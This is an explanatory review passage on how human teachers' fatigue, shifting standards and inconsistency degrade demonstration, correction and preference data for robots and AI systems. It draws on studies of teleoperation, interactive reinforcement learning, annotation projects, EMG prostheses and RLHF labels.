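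Whether corrections are worth a person's time also depends on how much time recordings take, and that is falling. Ordinary demonstrations in *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) took about 48 seconds each with resets, so 150 of them took two hours. The paper's own method needs about one minute of human time to film a task and scan the objects, and a computer then generates 2,000 simulated demonstrations in about two and a half hours. *Self-Augmented Robot Trajectory* (2025) has a person demonstrate a task and mark where it requires precision, and the robot then produces variations by itself. In simulation, this reduced data collection from 30.5 minutes to 17.8, and the person was busy for less than one minute of that time.

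C rises when recordings take less human time, even if corrections take no longer than before. In *Real2Sem2Real*, the human time per demonstration falls from 48 seconds to 0.03 seconds, not counting the robot setup that both approaches need. If the generated demonstrations were as useful as ordinary ones, C would rise by a factor of 1,600, far above the break-even value in the example. *EgoHumanoid-V2* shows that recordings made with less labour can be less useful. On a task of closing a laptop, 100 recordings of people doing it themselves took 31% less labour than 50 demonstrations with the robot, but the resulting policy scored 48% instead of 63%.

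## Fatigue and inconsistency in human teachers

Human teachers tire, lose interest and change their standards, but estimates of the effort that corrections take usually assume that all of a person's labels are equally good. An awkward way of giving feedback can also make labels unreliable from the start, as Laskey and colleagues found when ten people taught a real robot by two methods.

### Ten people and a robot arm

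The robot had to push one object out of a cluster of four until its centre was at least ten centimetres from the centres of the others. Its policy was a neural network that used an overhead view of the table to set how far the arm rotated and extended. The ten participants were students who knew robotics but not the two training methods.

Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations and labelled 40 of the robot's own runs, in two rounds of 20. The order of the two tasks varied between students. To label a run, they watched a video of it at half speed and used a mouse to show what the robot should have done at each moment.

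For each person, Laskey and colleagues trained one policy on all 60 demonstrations and another on the first 20 demonstrations plus the 40 labelled runs. They tested each policy 30 times. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained partly on labelled runs about 40%.

They suggest two causes. The robot's own runs led to awkward positions from which it had to back up or turn sharply, so the policy had more complicated behaviour to learn. The students may also have found it hard to label actions without seeing their effect. To check this, five of them gave five more demonstrations each and then tried to reproduce their own steering with the labelling tool. The correlation between the labels and the steering was 0.60 for rotation but only 0.22 for extension, so the extension labels accounted for about 5% of the variation in the steering.

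The evidence for the other cause is less direct. Policies trained partly on labelled runs made larger errors on held-out data of the same kind (3.4 millimetres per step, compared with 2.1 for extension), but either harder situations or noisier labels could explain the difference.

Takeovers largely solve the labelling problem, because operators feel the effects of their actions. But the operator still has to get the robot out of awkward positions, and the policy still has to learn to do the same. Takeovers also depend on the operator noticing trouble in time, so a tired operator could take over too late, even if they then steer well.

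Laskey and colleagues' experiment took about two hours per person, long enough for people to tire. They varied the order of the tasks, which made it less likely that fatigue would favour one method, but they didn't measure whether anyone's labels got worse.

### How feedback changes over time

People tend to give less feedback as training goes on. Guangliang Li and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, recruited 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam to train a program that played a version of Super Mario. Visitors pressed one key to reward the program and another to punish it for up to 15 minutes, and the program learned from this feedback using TAMER. The amount of feedback rose at first and then fell sharply.

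The program's score also rose and then fell, partly because of poor teaching and partly because visitors changed what they were teaching. Most began by teaching Mario to run to the right, which earns the most points. Many then tried to teach more complex behaviour, such as picking up mushrooms, which earned nothing in this version. To do that, they had to make the program unlearn some of its running. This lowered the score, although the visitors were getting closer to what they now wanted.

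*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites several other studies in which people gave less feedback over time. In some experiments people gave more praise when they saw the learner improve, but in others they gave less once it had adopted their advice. A drop in feedback doesn't prove fatigue, because MacGlashan and colleagues point out that gradually withdrawing praise can be a good teaching strategy, since the trainer doesn't have to keep rewarding an action the learner has mastered.

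Labels can also become less consistent over weeks. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in the southern African language Setswana as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Their agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh, about two months later. With five labels, this means two students chose the same label about 94% of the time in the first batch and 68% in the seventh.

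Two of the students also gave runs of the same label more often, which may be a sign of inattention. All three worked faster as the project went on, but they had already stopped speeding up when agreement fell most steeply, so speed doesn't explain the drop. Timing predicted agreement better. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three had labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for those they had labelled more than a day apart. The later batches coincided with tests and deadlines, and the students spread their work over more days, so it is hard to separate the effect of the gaps from that of fatigue. The near-perfect agreement within a minute could also mean that the students were working side by side.

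Much larger projects have found almost no decline in accuracy. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) analysed nearly nine million annotations that paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk produced over three to nine months, focusing on workers who had completed at least 100 tasks. Average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing images and from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers about them, but rose from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking other people's answers. The descriptions became slightly more repetitive.

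These workers could stop whenever they liked, whereas the students had to label a fixed set of tweets during term. The workers' questions were also more factual than whether an ironic tweet is negative or neutral. Hata and colleagues looked only at people who had completed 100 tasks, so they would have missed anyone who tired and left earlier.

Product ratings can drift too, usually upwards. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017), in *Reputation in the Long-Run*, studied an online marketplace where average ratings had risen sharply. They attribute at least 35–45% of the rise to lower standards rather than greater satisfaction. The published version, *Reputation Inflation* (2022), reports rising ratings in five marketplaces. The proposed explanation is that a bad public rating harms the person who receives it, which makes it unpleasant to give, and that as good ratings become normal, a merely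 decent one starts to look bad. When the original marketplace introduced private ratings, people were candid, but those ratings began to inflate once they became public. Someone who privately rates a chatbot's answer has less reason to be kind, so the same drift may not occur there.

### Tired muscles

With prostheses, fatigue changes the data even if the user's intention stays the same. In *Estimating the EMG response exclusively to fatigue* (2016), people contracted a muscle at maximum effort for as long as they could. When their force had dropped to half its maximum, the EMG signal was still at about 70% of its maximum. The study attributes 21 percentage points of that to fatigue alone, so a fresh muscle producing the same force would have given about 49%. The figures varied widely between people, and few everyday movements require maximum effort. But a decoder that relies on signal strength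 could repeatedly misread a tired user in the same direction.

Most participants in *User experience of controlling the DEKA Arm with EMG pattern recognition* said that controlling a prosthetic arm with muscle signals tired them. Some described a cycle in which fatigue made their signals less distinct, so they contracted their muscles harder and became even more tired. *Study of stability of time-domain features for electromyographic pattern recognition* notes that amputees have reported fatigue after several hours of use.

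Laboratory studies may miss much of this fatigue. According to the review *Causes of Performance Degradation in Non-invasive Electromyographic Pattern Recognition*, researchers usually keep trials short and let people rest between them, which isn't possible for someone wearing a prosthesis all day. In the rhythm game, which took one to two hours in total, players' signals became more informative from round to round, so practice seems to have outweighed any fatigue.

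### Telling the causes apart

Physical tiredness, boredom, loss of trust and a change of standard can all reduce the amount of feedback, but they leave different errors in the data. Developers could test for each of them separately:

| Cause | Likely effect on the data | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Physical tiredness | Late takeovers, unsteady movements, muscle signals that drift | Repeat the task after a rest |
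| Boredom | Missing labels, careless answers, long runs of the same answer | Switch to a different task |
| Loss of trust | No feedback at all, or takeovers the policy didn't need | Show people what their feedback changed |
| Change of standard | A different score for the same behaviour | Replay an early run and ask for a new score |

Loss of trust is the hardest of these to find evidence for. Someone who has corrected the same mistake three times without improvement may decide that correcting it again is pointless. The amount of feedback people gave in the museum experiment doesn't show whether they had lost trust, were bored or were satisfied.

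A change in a teacher's standard is especially easy to miss because each label may look reasonable by itself. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that changes in a rater's state during a session could systematically distort preference labels, and that this distortion could pass through the reward model into the language model.

### Random errors and bias

Whether more data can repair bad labels depends on the kind of error. Suppose that the right steering angle in some state is 10 degrees to the left, and that the policy learns the average of the labels it receives there. One driver's labels are right on average but vary around 10 degrees with a standard deviation of 4 degrees. Another driver's labels vary just as much, but she has become tired and steers 2 degrees too little on average. With n independent labels, the typical error of the average is 4/√n degrees for the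 first driver and √(2² + 4²/n) degrees for the second:

| Number of labels | Random error only | Random error and bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0° | 4.5° |
| 100 | 0.4° | 2.04° |
| 10,000 | 0.04° | 2.00° |

With enough labels, the first policy steers almost perfectly, while the second settles at 8 degrees. The theorem on noisy experts also requires the correct action to be the most common label in every state.

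If labels are missing at random, the only effect is a smaller sample, and losing three quarters of the labels doubles the random error. It is worse if people stop labelling at difficult moments, because the policy then gets the least feedback in the situations where it most needs help.

Robot data show a similar contrast between errors that average out and errors that don't. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) trained policies on demonstrations with unnecessary detours. The policies reproduced about 90% of the extra distance but only 45% of the extra jerkiness. When 80% of the demonstrations contained detours, the robot took 29% longer.

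Errors that add up to zero across a dataset can still harm the policy trained on it. The team shifted the recorded joint positions by a fixed amount within each batch of demonstrations, using equal and opposite shifts across batches. The trained policy succeeded at the precise part of a test-tube task in 20% of 30 trials, compared with 63.3% after training on correct recordings. When a quarter of the recordings were correct and the rest had shifts that did not add up to zero, it succeeded in 66.7% of trials. These were calibration errors rather than human ones, but a person who works differently from day to day could also produce data that are consistent within each session and contradictory across sessions.

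Teachers can seem inconsistent when they act on information the robot lacks. In another of the team's experiments, a robot had to pick up a block outside its camera's view, using the nearer arm. When the operators already knew where the block was, the policy trained on their recordings chose the correct arm about half the time, no better than chance. When they first moved the robot to look for the block, the policy chose correctly in all 30 trials. The operators made no mistakes in either case, but the first set of recordings didn't show why they chose each arm.

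For language models, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports that often more than 20% of preference labels in real datasets are wrong or inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that the inconsistency in two datasets leaned in particular directions, so better averaging would not correct it as it would most random errors. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

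### When only some people respond

A product's developers can also get a biased picture from users who are all honest and consistent. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied, but only 1% of the satisfied users leave a rating, compared with 5% of the dissatisfied ones. The developers receive 8 good ratings and 10 bad ones, so approval appears to be 44% instead of 80%. With a million users, they receive 8,000 good ratings and 10,000 bad ones, and apparent approval is still 44%. If satisfied users then get bored with rating and respond half as often, it falls to 29%, although nobody has changed their mind.

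Volunteers who teach robots also select themselves. In *RoboCrowd* (2024), 231 people used a robot over two weeks, and on most days more than two thirds of users were new. Participants spent 54% of their time on the set tasks and 36% playing freely. A project like this avoids long shifts, but it collects many of its demonstrations from beginners, and the people who come back may not be typical.

Self-selection among workers was more useful in Hata and colleagues' study. The researchers varied how accurate work had to be to be accepted, in an experiment with 1,134 people. A higher requirement didn't make people more careful. Those who already met it carried on as before, while those who fell short tended to leave. This improves the average quality of the labels, but for subjective questions it could also remove people whose opinions differ from the majority's.

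### Recording demonstrations is tiring too

Behaviour cloning can also tire people, since somebody has to record the demonstrations. The Maniformer team timed how long operators could work before they reported discomfort. On average, they lasted about 62 minutes with an ordinary screen, 63 with a 3D screen and 19 with a virtual-reality headset. Each device had only nine sessions, and the averages for the 3D screen and the headset leave out two unusually short sessions each. Including those would lower the averages to about 54 and 16 minutes.

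Over longer periods, practice can matter more than fatigue. Six of the team's operators moved between 180 and 400 items per hour when they started and between 790 and 1,030 after five to seven weeks. This gain in speed doesn't show whether their movements also became better examples. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) points out that even large, widely used datasets contain inconsistent or inefficient demonstrations.

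A direct comparison would have the same people record demonstrations and give corrections for equally long shifts, and would measure how the quality of each changed. Participants in Laskey and colleagues' study used both methods, but the study didn't track how the quality of the labels or the demonstrations changed during the session, so it remains unclear which method tires people more. Demonstrations require constant control, while takeovers alternate between control and watching, which may tire the hands less but demand more attention.

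### What helps

Changes to the equipment have some of the clearest measured effects. Replacing the headset with a screen more than tripled the time before discomfort, though a headset is better for tasks in which the operator has to look around. The Maniformer team also let operators switch less often between controlling different parts of the robot, by having software control the waist and the operator's head movements control the base and head. This cut the median time for moving an item from the floor to a table from 35.7 to 16.7 seconds, so operators could record the same number of demonstrations in less than half the time, although the team didn't measure whether they felt less tired.

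Shorter sessions are an obvious remedy, but the evidence for them is weaker. In *FOMI* (2026), operators recorded demonstrations in ten-minute sessions with two-minute breaks, but the study didn't compare this schedule with a longer one. The evidence for calling on a person less often has a similar gap. LazyDAgger greatly reduced the number of interruptions in simulation, but the supervisor in those tests was a program that couldn't get tired. *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017) suggests giving people a fixed amount of feedback to use, which might also reduce fatigue.

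Turning robot teaching into a game makes it more enjoyable, at least for an hour. In *RoboCade* (Mirchandani, Tang and colleagues, 2025), 18 beginners controlled a robot arm through an ordinary interface and through one with sound effects, goals and points. They rated the game version 24% higher for both enjoyment and motivation, and completed 77.1% of their tasks with it, compared with 69.7% with the ordinary interface. In a separate test, adding 200 demonstrations from the games raised policies' success on three related tasks by 16 to 56 percentage points. But the policies used for comparison received no extra demonstrations, so this doesn't show that game data are better than ordinary data. The study also didn't test whether people would keep playing once the novelty wore off.

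Competition helped in the museum too. Visitors who could see how their family or friends were doing trained better programs, and the best trainers benefited most. They didn't give significantly more feedback, so the gain may have come from better feedback.

Simplifying feedback can make training worse. *Multi-trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning System* (2022) tries to make judging easier by having trainers say only whether an action was the best one. But when Guangliang Li and colleagues reduced their visitors' feedback to positive or negative signals, the program no longer recovered after people changed their goals, as it did when it used the combined weight of their key presses. They tested this by replaying recorded sessions, so visitors couldn't respond to the program's new mistakes.

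Training the teachers is another option. In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021), beginners who received guidance on the quality of their demonstrations gave better ones, and the simulated robot learned more as a result. This addresses a lack of skill rather than fatigue, but people could need to give fewer demonstrations if each one is better.

Developers can also spare people some of the testing. After each song in the rhythm game, Freitag and colleagues automatically tested many versions of the decoder on previously recorded signals and gave the player only the one with the highest score. This worked better than using the last version. Testing every version with the player would have been more reliable but more tiring.

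Asking several people the same question reduces random errors. If each of five people is independently wrong 20% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But if 60% of people favour the wrong answer, the majority of a group of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. Giving more weight to reliable teachers can help if the developers know who is reliable. Hata and colleagues predicted a worker's accuracy at the end of a project from the first five tasks, with an average error of 3.4%. This was possible because other workers could check the answers.

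Preferences often have no correct answer to check against, and consistency is a poor substitute, since someone who always picks the longer of two answers is also consistent. Removing inconsistent annotators, as Ghafouri and colleagues did, changes the result but does not prove that the new result is closer to what people want. Consistency still matters when the advice is good. In simulations for *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), consistency affected learning much more than the amount of advice did, and more advice from an inconsistent teacher slightly reduced the learner's reward.

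Language models used as teachers don't tire, but they can make the same mistake every time. Abdulmumin and colleagues tested several on their Setswana tweets, using the students' majority labels as the correct answers. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5 from 2025, scored 62.2 out of 100 on a measure that accounts for both missed and false labels across the three main categories. Newer models may do better, and some of the apparent errors may be the students' mistakes. Replacing the students with GPT-5 would have avoided the decline in their consistency over two months, but its labels would often have differed from theirs from the first day.
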